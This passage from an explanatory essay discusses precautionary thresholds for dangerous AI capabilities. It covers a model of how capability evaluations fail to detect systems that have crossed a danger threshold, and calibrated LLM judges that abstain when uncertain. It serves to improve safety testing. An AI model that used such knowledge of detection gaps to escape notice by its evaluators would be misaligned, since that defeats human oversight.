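One successful precaution is weak support for a rule that will also produce many unnecessary ones. Even with perfect calibration, about nine out of ten actions taken on estimates just above 0.10 will be false alarms. That follows from the cost ratio, so anyone who finds this too many would need to argue for a different ratio.

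A better objection is that step 5 can lower the effective threshold further than the cost ratio justifies. If halving the log-odds counts as a defensible correction, any raw estimate above 0.012 can produce a disputed verdict, and the rule then allows people to treat the threshold as met. A cut-off of 0.012 would suit someone who thinks a miss is 81 times as bad as a false alarm, but the stated ratio was nine.

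The reply to this objection is that a temporary precaution does less harm than a permanent one. Suppose a month of safeguards is a tenth as bad as a full false alarm, prevents the harm during that month, and ends with a test that settles the question. The cut-off for that month is 0.1/(0.1 + 9) = 0.011, almost exactly what the rule implies. This reply is convincing only if the test takes place, because without it the precaution becomes permanent and the objection is right.

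People who can defend weights for the different corrections can instead average the corrected probabilities, which is less cautious. With half of the weight on no correction and a quarter on each of the others, the panel's average is 0.155, so the decision is still to act. A raw estimate of 0.03 would give an average of 0.05 and no action, even though halving its log-odds gives 0.15. Averaging follows the cost ratio more closely, but people can easily choose weights that give the answer they want.

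Precaution also has a political drawback. A developer can reasonably take precautions at a probability of 0.15, but it will struggle to persuade a competitor to do the same. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and its tests often could not show whether a model had passed one. It applied the safeguards anyway, but it concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act together.

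### How tests miss a crossing

A negative test result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected a system that had met the threshold. If the test above missed 40 per cent of such systems instead of 20, a negative result would leave the highest of the three estimates at 0.15, and the verdict would still be in dispute.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how such misses arise as AI systems improve. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Tests at each level may or may not detect what a system can do, and evaluators take the highest level detected as their estimate. The model has no false positives, so the estimate can only be too low. If tests detect danger at a constant rate of k per unit of the scale, the chance that they have not yet noticed a system d units past the threshold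 is

e^(−kd)

Well above the bottom of the scale, the estimate is on average 1/k too low. Bova and colleagues compared thorough testing with thinner testing at a quarter of the rate. In two of their scenarios, the detection rate fell to 0.1 above level 6 because evaluators had not built tests for greater dangers. They assumed that danger rises by one unit per time step:

| Testing | Average delay, if noticed | Chance of never noticing |
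|---|---|---|
| Thorough at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost 0 |
| Thinner at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 0.1 |
| Thorough up to level 6 only | Just under 0.5 steps | About 0.1 |
| Thinner up to level 6 only | 1.27 steps | 0.4 |

The average delays are misleading on their own. The last scenario has a shorter average delay than the second only because the average leaves out the 40 per cent of cases in which nobody ever notices the crossing. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, either kind of testing has an over 80 per cent chance of missing the crossing.

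Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the test budget between the area around the threshold and the area just ahead of current systems. With tests only around the threshold, evaluators can't see systems approaching it and may be unprepared when one arrives, while testing only just ahead of current systems lets the estimates fall further and further behind. They also simulated competition that causes companies to cut spending on new tests. The estimates improved at first, while the early tests were still useful, then suddenly became much too low just past the threshold.

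These numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that it is hard to infer a detection rate from published evaluations. Real tests can also give false positives. Even so, evaluators who report a negative result should estimate how often their tests would come back negative even if the threshold had been met.

### Judges that may abstain

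It may be better to let a language model abstain when it is uncertain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that does this and limits the error rate of the verdicts it accepts. A judge model marks another model's answer to a factual question as true or false. The system accepts the verdict if the judge's token probabilities favour it strongly enough. Otherwise, it searches the web and has the judge mark the answer again using the top three results. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains.

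The system uses labelled questions to set two uncertainty thresholds, one applied before the search and one after. For each pair of thresholds, it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate. It keeps the pair that accepts the most verdicts with a bound below a target. If a pair is fixed in advance, the true error rate is below its bound with 95 per cent confidence. Choosing among many pairs weakens this guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that accounts for the choice.

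They tested four judges on answers from two models to four sets of questions, using 1,000 labels per set. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations, but strict targets left few verdicts:

| Target error rate | Share of verdicts accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0–21% |
| 10% | 0–89% |
| 20% | 14–100% |

The judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably abstain less. But even if a judge never errs, it takes 59 labelled, accepted verdicts to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is at most 5 per cent.

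The labels must also come from the same kind of case. Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the task, the judge or the model under assessment requires recalibration. New web results caused no trouble when they repeated the searches three months later, but a new AI system would require new labels, and a threshold question has none. The guarantee also gives false alarms and misses equal weight. Suppose 5 per cent of accepted verdicts are wrong, and a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9. The average loss per accepted verdict is then 0.05 if all the errors are false alarms and 0.45 if they are all misses.

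Abstaining judges are more useful for marking the tasks in a direct test. People can label a sample of the tasks, let the judge mark those it is sure about, and mark the rest themselves. This saves little work on 200 tasks but could save a lot on several thousand. The marks have to meet a strict accuracy target when the result is near a threshold. If 5 per cent of the tasks are failures wrongly marked as successes, and there are no other errors, a system that completes 46 per cent of the tasks could appear to complete 51.
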